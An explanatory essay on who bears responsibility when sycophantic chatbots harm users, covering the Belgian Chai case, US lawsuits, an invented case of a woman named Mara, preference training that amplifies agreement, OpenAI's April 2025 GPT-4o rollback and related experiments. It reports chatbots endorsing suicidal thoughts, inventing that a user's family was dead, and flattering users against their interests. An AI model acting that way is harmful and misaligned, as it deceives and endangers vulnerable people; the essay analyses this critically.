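# Who is responsible when a chatbot that mirrors its user causes harm

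## Systems that reflect their users, and what being responsible means

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text how to produce plausible replies. Many chatbots adopt the tone a user asks for and often match the mood the user shows. This is usually harmless, and it is part of why people like using them. But since 2023 several families have blamed such conversations for a suicide or a mental breakdown. It is hard to say who is responsible in these cases, because the user asked for the tone, the model produced the words, and the company behind the model wrote neither the request nor the reply.

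An early chatbot's replies could be traced to the person who wrote its rules. ELIZA, a 1966 program by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a psychotherapist. As 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* explains, it looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and returned it in a simple phrase or question, or used a stock line such as "please go on" if that failed. People still told it intimate things. Anyone who wondered why it had given a particular reply could find the rule behind it. A language model has no such rules, and its developer, the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves, makes some kinds of reply more likely than others but doesn't write the replies itself.

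Some companies advertise chatbots that reflect their users. *Chatbots and Agency*, a 2025 ethics case study by Raicu, describes a man who chose his chatbot's type of "relationship", personality traits and interests from the developer's options. The company had also promoted a feature that let its chatbots message users unprompted, promising "zero scripts". After some months, the man told his chatbot, as an experiment, that he was thinking of suicide, and it supported the idea. His choices can't fully explain that reply, because a second chatbot from the same company, with its default settings unchanged, also went along with him when he repeated the test.

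### Companions, assistants and two kinds of mirroring

A companion app is a chatbot that its maker markets for a simulated relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five widely used companion apps, counts 16 such apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025, and identifies extensive customisation as a distinctive feature. A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is meant to help with whatever the user needs, from recipes to computer code. In research reviewed by *Digital Companionship* (2025), people who talk to assistants tend to see a clear boundary between themselves and the machine, while people who talk to companions do not. The same paper finds that the two categories overlap in practice.

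One message can turn an assistant into something close to a companion, and a stranger may have written that message. Sophie Rottenberg, an American who died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29, mostly used ChatGPT to look up recipes, edit her CV and think of names for a puppy. But she also told it to be her therapist, using a popular prompt that someone had shared on Reddit, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT introduced itself as Harry, her personal therapist. How a company labels its product therefore does little to determine what the company should be responsible for.

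Mirroring means fitting a reply to the preferences a user has stated or to the feelings a user shows. A stated preference is an instruction, as when a user writes "be on my side" and the chatbot takes her side. Feelings have to be inferred from what she writes. A user who types that nothing will ever get better has given no instruction, yet a chatbot that matches her mood may answer that things do sound hopeless. The two can also conflict, as when someone demands blunt criticism in a message that sounds wretched. The difference matters considerably for judging blame, because a company that defends a reply by pointing to what the user asked for has a defence, at best, only for mirroring stated preferences.

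Many people value being mirrored. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot support among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, quotes the remark "Everyone tears me down, AI build me up." Its coding scheme groups mirroring feelings with listening and reassurance under "emotional attunement", and keeps advice in a separate category. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, tries to make a finer distinction between validating a feeling and agreeing with a belief, but the distinction is awkward to apply. Under the audit's instructions, if a user complains about a partner and the chatbot answers "Sounds like his priorities are elsewhere", the reply counts as emotional validation. That may be a sensible rule for sorting replies, but the reply also makes a claim about the partner after the chatbot has heard only one side, and the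 user might act on it. Mirroring becomes sycophancy when the user's approval comes ahead of the truth or the user's own good.

### The case of Mara

In an invented case, a 34-year-old named Mara tells a companion app to be supportive and never argue with her. Over three weeks she tells it that she is a burden to her sister, and the app agrees that keeping her distance would be kind. Mara breaks off contact with her sister, stops her treatment, and ends up in hospital.

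Both kinds of mirroring are at work. "Never argue" is a stated preference. Feeling like a burden is an emotional state, though it comes with a factual claim about the sister, who might well have denied it. A fair number of parties might have to answer for what happened:

- Mara, who set the tone and took the decisions.
- The developer, which chose how the model would behave, partly through preference training (adjusting a model towards replies that people rate highly).
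- The deployer, meaning the company that offers the model to users. This may be the developer or a separate business that rents the model.
- Whoever made an earlier model, if the developer started from one.
- Individual engineers and managers, including those who approved the release.
- The author of any ready-made character or prompt that Mara borrowed.
- Her sister and the clinicians treating her, if they had signs of trouble and let them pass.
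- Regulators, who set the terms on which such apps reach the public.
- The chatbot itself.

The chatbot itself can be ruled out early. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out that no legal system treats AI systems as persons, and argue that they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they lack consciousness or understanding. If any of these arguments is right, a company that says "the AI decided" has not named anyone who can be held responsible, and we have to look to people and institutions instead.

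With so many parties left, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues describe this as a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a wider failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, who had been negligent, was the only one held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. In Mara's case, the nearest person is the one who was hurt.

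### What "responsible" can mean

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and most later accounts start from his list. Five senses matter for Mara.

Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini, 2013) gives the example of a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a friend's party. The guest is causally responsible because he bumped the vase and it broke, whatever his state of mind. Weather can be responsible in this sense too. A cause doesn't have to be the only cause or the biggest one, so the app's reply could be a cause of Mara's break with her sister, along with much else in her life.

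Moral blame requires more than causing harm. A host may fairly resent and rebuke a guest who breaks a vase out of malice, but resentment would be out of place if another guest had shoved him into it, even though the damage is the same.

Answerability means owing an explanation. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) takes its core to be the ability to give an account of oneself. If somebody knocks you over in the street, you ask him why he did it. He may have a justification (a bicycle was about to hit you) or an excuse (something had badly frightened him). A good enough answer may remove the blame, but he still had to give it. Likewise, a company might owe Mara's family an account of why its app never disagreed with her, before anyone has decided whether the company did wrong.

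Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or repair it, and it can exist without moral blame. If a delivery driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, in many legal systems the employer must compensate the cyclist even if it took every care in hiring and training the driver.

The remaining sense of "responsible" is forward-looking and means having a duty to take care of something. A parent is responsible for looking after a child, even on days when nothing goes wrong. For a developer, the equivalent would be a duty to test the next version of the app on conversations like Mara's.

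People arguing about chatbots often switch between these senses of "responsible". Companies may say "the user steered the conversation", and the other side may say "their product told her to do it", as though either causal claim settled who is to blame. But a person can cause a disaster without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect.

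### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over the action, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what it involved. The idea goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which ties praise and blame to what people do voluntarily. An act is voluntary when its "moving principle" lies in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind does not meet the first condition, and a man who lets off a catapult when he only wants to show how it works does not meet the second.

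Ignorance isn't always an excuse, though. Aristotle observed that lawmakers punish people for not knowing what they could easily have learned, since it was in their power to take care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a modern example. John presses a button on a gym wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button.

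When the app answered Mara, nobody at the company was choosing the words, and probably nobody there knew she existed. Judged only on that moment, the company fails both conditions for blame. If Mara fails them too, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seemingly ought to answer although nobody meets the conditions for blame. Aristotle pointed out that you can't get a stone back once you have thrown it, but it was in your power to throw it. The company likewise had control earlier, when it trained the model and decided to release it, so blame has to be assessed by what it did then.

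Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge blame requires. Most writers on the subject ask whether the agent could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, not whether he actually did. Some hold that he must have had in mind the kind of event that occurred, while others think it is enough that he expected somebody to get hurt. On the strict view, a developer would have to foresee something like a patient giving up treatment after weeks of agreement from the chatbot. On the looser view, it is enough that the developer should have expected constant agreement to harm some people in distress.

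The philosopher Michael Zimmerman makes a more radical argument. If ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant, then that blame must rest on some earlier act, such as throwing away the booklet, and they must have known that act was wrong. If we trace blame back this way, very few people are blameworthy for anything they did unawares. The usual reply is the example of a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. Most of us would blame her even though she had no conscious thought of danger. The reply seems even stronger when applied to a company, because a company can assign staff to find out what its product does to people, or decide not to.

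### How the question became urgent

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the death by suicide of a man it called Pierre, a health researcher in his thirties with two children. He had become intensely anxious about climate change and had confided for six weeks in Eliza, the default chatbot on an app called Chai. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) drew on an interview with his widow and on the saved conversations. The newspaper found that Eliza "never contradicted him" and went along with his reasoning almost systematically. Eliza also went well beyond reflecting him, telling him that his wife and children were dead and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. When he shared suicidal thoughts, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*.

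His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist who had treated him agreed. But he had also gone through a bad period a year before he found the app. His wife took him to an emergency department then, and the psychiatrist on duty sent him home. All of this comes from his family's testimony and a newspaper's reading of the conversations, so it can't settle who was responsible, though it is enough to raise the question.

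Chai built its model on GPT-J, an open-source model from EleutherAI. One of Chai's founders told reporters for Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because Chai itself had done the work of making the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging". Chai then added a message pointing users to help when a conversation turned to suicide, but Vice could still get dangerous replies from the app by asking for them outright. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, said it was important to identify "the nature of the responsibilities", Belga News Agency reported.

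American courts soon had to consider who was responsible. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. More suits against OpenAI followed that November, and in 2026 a father brought one over Google's Gemini. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), the lawyer Meetali Jain, whose cases involve both ChatGPT and Character.AI, described newer complaints about smaller platforms. Her clients allege self-harm, suicide, and delusions that a chatbot contributed to.

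### The order of the questions

Porter and colleagues recommend starting with who caused an event and who had which duties, and only then asking about liability and blame, because blame and liability depend on the earlier answers. They allow that one could begin with the duties instead. With a mirrored reply there is something to establish even before causation, since so many hands shaped the words. And the user's wishes come in only after the developer's foresight and control, because a request can lighten only a responsibility that the developer would otherwise bear. For Mara, that gives the following order:

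1. Whose choices produced the reply?
2. Did the reply contribute to the harm?
3. What could the developer have foreseen, and what could it have changed?
4. How much difference does it make that Mara asked for support without argument?
5. Does the developer answer as the author of the words, or as the manufacturer of a product?
6. What care did it owe to a user in crisis, meaning someone at serious near-term risk, and what would that care have involved?
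7. How should the parties share the blame, and who should repair what?

If the answer to the second question is no, the developer is not to blame for Mara's hospital stay. The sixth question is still open, because a company can fail in its duty of care to a user who, by luck, is not harmed.

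## Finding which choices produced the reply

Sending the same messages to many chatbots can test whether a chatbot only gives back what its user puts in, which would leave little to ask the company about. A mirror should return much the same thing whoever made it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each making some claim, and used an AI grader to count how often 14 models went along with a claim they should have corrected or questioned. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. They all received the same messages, so the difference has to come from what the developers did.

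The user's choices also affect the reply. When the invented users signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, the models wrongly went along with them 34% of the time on average, compared with 14% when the users seemed open to it. Mara's request, "Never argue with me," is a signal of this kind, so it probably made agreement more likely.

The mirror claim is also right that the user usually goes first. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a human flatterer will steer a conversation towards an opening for praise, while a chatbot usually waits for the user to state a view or show a feeling. (There are exceptions, such as when Eliza, the chatbot in the Belgian case, told a man that his wife and children were dead.) But how a chatbot responds to a cue depends on several layers of decisions, most of them made before the user has typed anything.

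### How developers train a model to please

The model first learns how people console, flatter and agree with one another from the text in its training data. The people who wrote that text had no say in its use. The developer either chose the text or chose to build on someone else's model, as Chai did with GPT-J. Next, the developer usually trains the model on example replies, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as ideal responses written by humans or existing models.

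Some sycophancy is already there at this point. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the early study that much later work builds on, found it in Anthropic's Claude 2 before reinforcement learning had started. Preference training therefore can't be the only source, though it is the one researchers have studied most. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure:

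1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A rater picks the better one. The rater is usually a person, but can be another AI model working from written criteria.
3. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives any reply a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more often a rater should prefer the higher-scoring reply.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. A low β lets the scores move the model a long way.

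Their own method merges the last two steps, but it aims at the same result.

Raters make the individual choices, but the company hires them (or buys their ratings), decides which messages they see, tells them what to look for and sets their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared conditions can bias many raters in the same direction. Companies often check the quality of ratings by measuring how often raters agree, which would miss a bias they all share.

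When an AI model rates replies, people still choose the criteria, and criteria that sound kind can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking schemes for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and the one for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on schemes for 20 such qualities, and on schemes that favoured the opposite of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training for the qualities and 36.9% after training for their opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers chose those 20 qualities because they expected to find it, so the result is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often.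 Still, a companion app's managers could easily ask for "supportive" replies and get a model that won't correct users.

### From a 60% lean to a 98% habit

Suppose raters compare an agreeable reply with one that questions the user, and they prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time. The standard statistical model of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, converts that percentage into a gap between the two scores:

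reward gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

In the formula that Rafailov and colleagues give for the ideal result of training, the model weights each reply by exp(reward/β). The odds of the agreeable reply therefore grow by a factor of exp(reward gap/β). With β = 0.1, their default setting, that factor is

exp(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 58

If the model was equally likely to give either reply at the start, the odds of the agreeable reply rise from even to about 58 to 1, so the model now gives it about 98% of the time.

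With β = 0.5, which the same researchers used for a summarising task, the figure would be about 69%. With β = 1 it would be 60%, the same as the raters' own preference. The raters have the same mild preference in all these cases, and the developer's choice of β turned it into a near-certain habit. A developer who says "people preferred it" is describing the 60% accurately but leaving out the effect of that choice.

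The example makes strong assumptions: there are only two possible replies, the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and training reaches its exact mathematical optimum. Real training is less exact and mixes several rewards that can offset one another. The result also depends on equal starting odds. A model that began with a 1% chance of agreeing would end at about 37%, so a strong initial tendency to correct people gives some protection.

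β controls how strongly training amplifies the raters' preference, whichever reply they prefer. If 60% of raters had preferred the questioning reply, the same setting would have cut the agreeable one to about 2%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that stronger training amplifies whichever kind of reply the scores favour, and that the preference itself has to come from the ratings. They also checked how often real reward models favour the sycophantic reply. For factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first one, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they picked the best-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the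 others.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable reply won somewhat more often than it lost in three collections of ratings, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless because the claims deserved agreement. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

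That is a fair reading of the ratings, but it doesn't tell us how training on them would affect a model, and the researchers didn't train models on this data. Under the assumptions above, even a 56% preference for one kind of reply would lead a model to give it 92% of the time. The researchers also note that a model rewarded for agreeing with true claims may learn to agree in general. The developer chooses whose ratings to use, and that choice makes a large difference. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, which roughly describes Mara's belief about her sister, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points. In a collection from five countries, designed to capture diverse values, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply.

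### Instructions, memory and the conversation

After training, a company can still steer the model with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that it places before every conversation and that users don't normally see. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured how much such a prompt can change a chatbot's replies. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's existing leaning. When they prompted it to be more sycophantic, the gap rose to 59 points. They also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot and far less so than the prompted one, and they found no upward trend over time. Companies could evidently make their products much more flattering with a few lines of text, and most have chosen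 not to.

A deployer that rents a model usually writes these instructions but can't redo the training. If Mara's app came from such a business, the deployer and the model's developer would each control different choices behind the reply she received.

Both the company and the user shape personalisation. In the experiment with 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the invented user directly before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long conversation with personal content raised agreement by about two points, even when the content came from a different invented person, while a long exchange about maths and science slightly reduced it. These were artificial profiles in a fixed test,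 so the results don't measure how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use, but they do suggest that a profile can affect a model's replies. The user supplies the facts in the profile, but the company decides whether to store them, how to summarise them and when to give them to the model.

Users can also try to increase or reduce a chatbot's flattery, though how much it changes depends on the model's training. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some people described trying to curb the flattery by giving the chatbot a persona or by changing how they worded their messages, such as using a positive or commanding tone. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation.

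The last layer is the conversation, which the user and the chatbot write together. Each new reply depends on everything in the exchange so far, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that models were more likely to give an answer if it was already in the transcript than if they were answering afresh, even when the researchers had planted it there. After three weeks, Mara's app would have had a long record of its own agreement in the transcript, which could have made it more likely to keep agreeing.

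The reply also depends partly on chance. A model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and usually draws from them at random, so the same conversation could have produced a different reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One episode shows several of these layers changing within a few days. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

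In its second account, of 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined separate changes to how the model used feedback from users, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, it had said more simply that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

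Unlike a hired rater, a user who presses thumbs-up is rating a reply to their own message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that relying on such ratings makes models more sycophantic, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward replies that agree with it. They haven't tested the conjecture, but OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for the model, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the process. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to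 like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

As far as these accounts show, nobody at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. But people there added the thumbs signal, decided how much it would count, and approved the release despite the testers' doubts. The millions of users who pressed the buttons didn't decide that their presses would train the model. OpenAI accepts this, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". The reversal is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the chatbot mirrors its user. ChatGPT's users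 presumably wrote similar messages on Tuesday and Saturday, and the replies changed because the company had changed the model.

Both accounts come from the company, and neither gives the weights of the signals or names the people who approved the release. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (August 2025) lists open questions for AI companies, including who authorises updates, whether staff targets took sycophancy into account, and whether companies have tested its effect on user growth. Without answers to such questions, outsiders can trace a change in a chatbot's behaviour to a company but not to anyone inside it.

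### What tests of sycophancy measure

A company might defend itself by citing a good score on a sycophancy test. The score's relevance to a reply like Mara's depends on what the test measures.

The 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants on four tasks, mostly involving facts and feedback. In one task, the researchers answered a model's reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Those models are long out of date. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models in 2026, and Claude Opus 5 did not shift its verdicts on short moral stories at all when a user pushed back.

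Other models shifted a good deal. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did with no pushback. When the user only expressed some doubt, the increase was under 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the doubt. Across the models, the ranking for one kind of pushback had almost no relation to the ranking for the other. The effect of pushback was also nearly 40 points larger on stories where the model's verdict already varied without it. An average over many easy cases will therefore understate the effect on a person who brings one hard decision, such as whether to keep away from a sister.

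Part of the trouble is that researchers use one word for several behaviours. Du and colleagues separate agreement about facts, about judgements and about feelings. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, distinguish agreeing from withholding a challenge. Mara's app did both. It agreed that she should keep her distance and, in three weeks, never questioned her belief that she was a burden.

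Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed widely about which behaviours count. They readily applied the word to a model that bends to a user's opinions or gives unearned praise, but their average rating was close to neutral when a model deferred through tone or left out feedback that might hurt. Similarly, 44 of the papers dealt with open agreement on checkable matters, and only five with subtly soothing the user's feelings. The review also found that two well-known tests gave opposite rankings for Google's Gemini. It was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures giving way on facts, and the least on ELEPHANT, which measures validation in personal advice.

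Company rules have a similar gap. Ye and colleagues read OpenAI's as treating sycophancy mainly as a failure of accuracy, and Anthropic's as a failure of character in someone the user trusts. They found that neither set of rules clearly covers slanted framing or leaving out another point of view. A model could do well on most tests, follow its developer's written rules, and still answer Mara as her app did.

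### Tracing the reply to Mara

Rerunning the conversation with one thing changed would be better evidence about a single reply than any general score. Huang and Zhang measured the effect of a user's line by deleting it and running the model again on the otherwise unchanged transcript. An investigator could do the same with Mara's conversation, changing only one thing at a time, by removing "never argue", clearing the app's memory, changing the hidden instructions or loading an earlier version of the model. Each variant would need many runs, because replies vary by chance. But only the companies involved hold the old model, the instructions and the stored profile. If they refuse to run the test, or have deleted what it needs, the investigator has to rely on what is known about such systems in general.

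On that basis, and assuming the app has a memory, the table shows the most likely origin of each feature. Mara contributed to several features but didn't determine any of them alone.

| What the app did | Layer | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote in warm, fluent language | Training data and example replies | The developer, or the maker of the model it started from |
| Accepted that she was a burden | Preference training | The developer, which chose the ratings, the reward signals and β; raters supplied at most a lean |
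| Never disagreed in three weeks | Personalisation and written instructions | Mara asked for it; the developer or deployer decided that the request would have no exceptions |
| Matched her low mood | The conversation and preference training | Mara showed the feeling; the developer made matching it likely |
| Kept coming back to the idea of being a burden | Memory and the app's own earlier replies | Mara supplied the idea; the developer or deployer decided to store it and bring it up again |
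| Called it kind to keep her distance | Preference training and the conversation | Mara supplied the worry; the developer made approval a likely answer to it |
| Never asked how her sister saw things | Preference training and written instructions | The developer and the deployer, neither of which made such a question likely |
| Used those exact words | A random draw | Nobody chose the words; the developer chose to release a system that works this way |

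## Judging whether the reply contributed to the harm

The developer's choices may explain most of what the app told Mara, but she might have cut off her sister even without the app. She may have felt like a burden long before she told the app so, and she was already in treatment. We therefore need to ask separately whether the replies made a difference, and the answer depends partly on which test of causation we use.

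### Three tests of causation

The but-for test, the usual starting point in law and in everyday argument, is whether the harm would have happened without the reply. It is hard to apply to someone who was already at risk, because the answer is often "perhaps". But an earlier illness doesn't settle the matter in the company's favour. Suppose a man with brittle bones breaks his leg after a shove that would only have bruised someone else. The shove and the brittle bones are both but-for causes, because his leg wouldn't have broken if either had been absent.

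The test also depends on what "without the reply" means. Mara could have had no app, an app that listened without giving an opinion, or one that asked how her sister saw things. With no app, she might have brooded alone or phoned her sister. A company will tend to prefer the comparison with no app, since its product may have given her some comfort. But if the complaint is that the developer made the app too agreeable, the relevant comparison is with the less agreeable app it could have made.

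The but-for test fails when there are several sufficient causes. If two people separately set fires, and either fire would have destroyed the house, each can say that the house would have burned down anyway, but that should not excuse either of them. Under the sufficient-cause test, something is a cause if it was enough to bring about the harm, or was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough. If strangers on a forum had told Mara the same thing as the app in the same week, and she had acted on both, both would count as causes. Her low mood could also belong to the set, so her being at risk doesn't rule out the app's contribution. A fire that reaches a house after it has burned down didn't destroy it, and likewise the app would not count if she had made up her mind before she opened it.

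Under the probability test, a reply contributed to the harm if it made the harm more likely. This test is the easiest to apply to people at risk, because a reply can count as contributing even if the harm might have happened anyway. But it can mislead in a single case. Driving without sleep makes a crash more likely, yet if a tree falls on the car, tiredness wasn't the cause. Most research on chatbots is about probabilities, so it is better evidence of a company's general practice than of what happened to one user.

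### Experiments that compare agreement with criticism

The most direct experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people had asked whether they were in the wrong and other users had voted that they were. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

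They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having chosen their main analyses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. The table shows the difference in effect between endorsing and critical replies.

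| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

The effects were smallest when the conflict was real. In those cases, participants' willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Both results depended on whether the reply took the participant's side. A warm tone made no significant difference to either result, and neither did the belief that a human had written the reply. Replies that took the participant's side were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and Mara's app never mentioned that point of view at all.

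The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from endorsement hardening people's views and how much from criticism softening them. That doesn't matter much for a developer choosing between the two kinds of reply, but it matters for judging whether Mara would have been better off with no app. The experiments also measured what people intended after a single conversation, and didn't track whether they later reconciled.

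*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study over several weeks, comes closer to Mara's situation. People repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot. They felt good in the moment but did not become more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives, and dealing with other people came to feel like more work. This change is in the same direction as breaking off contact, but much milder.

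*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence that a short conversation can have lasting effects. The researchers asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and two weeks later it was 7.0. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. The comparison topics couldn't reveal such a drift because they started near the middle, although the researchers report that further analyses ruled it out. Even if the effect is real, it came from a chatbot that argued against its users, whereas Mara's app agreed with her.

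### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

It may seem odd that agreement could change anyone's mind, since it only repeats what the person already thinks. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of how it could. Their simulated user is an ideal reasoner who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. To put it in terms of Mara's case, suppose that her sister wants to see her, and that Mara starts out thinking this is as likely as not. Each round has four steps:

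1. Mara voices an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that her sister wants distance, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as a missed call and a birthday message. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. With probability π (pi), the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply, which is whatever claim best supports the opinion Mara has just voiced, true or false. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.
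4. Mara updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

With these settings, each report multiplies the odds of the view it supports by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. One report that her sister is avoiding her moves Mara from 50% to 60% confidence in the false belief. She is then more likely to state that belief, so a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to support it again. When reports for the false belief outnumber reports against it by 12, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure. The researchers call this level of confidence in a falsehood a catastrophic spiral. The chatbot only ever supports the last thing she said, and isn't trying to convince her of anything.

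Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 rates of sycophancy. When the chatbot was impartial, simulated users very rarely became certain of a falsehood. This happened significantly more often even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened to half of the users when every reply was. A chatbot that made random false claims misled fewer users than one that chose its false claims to please them.

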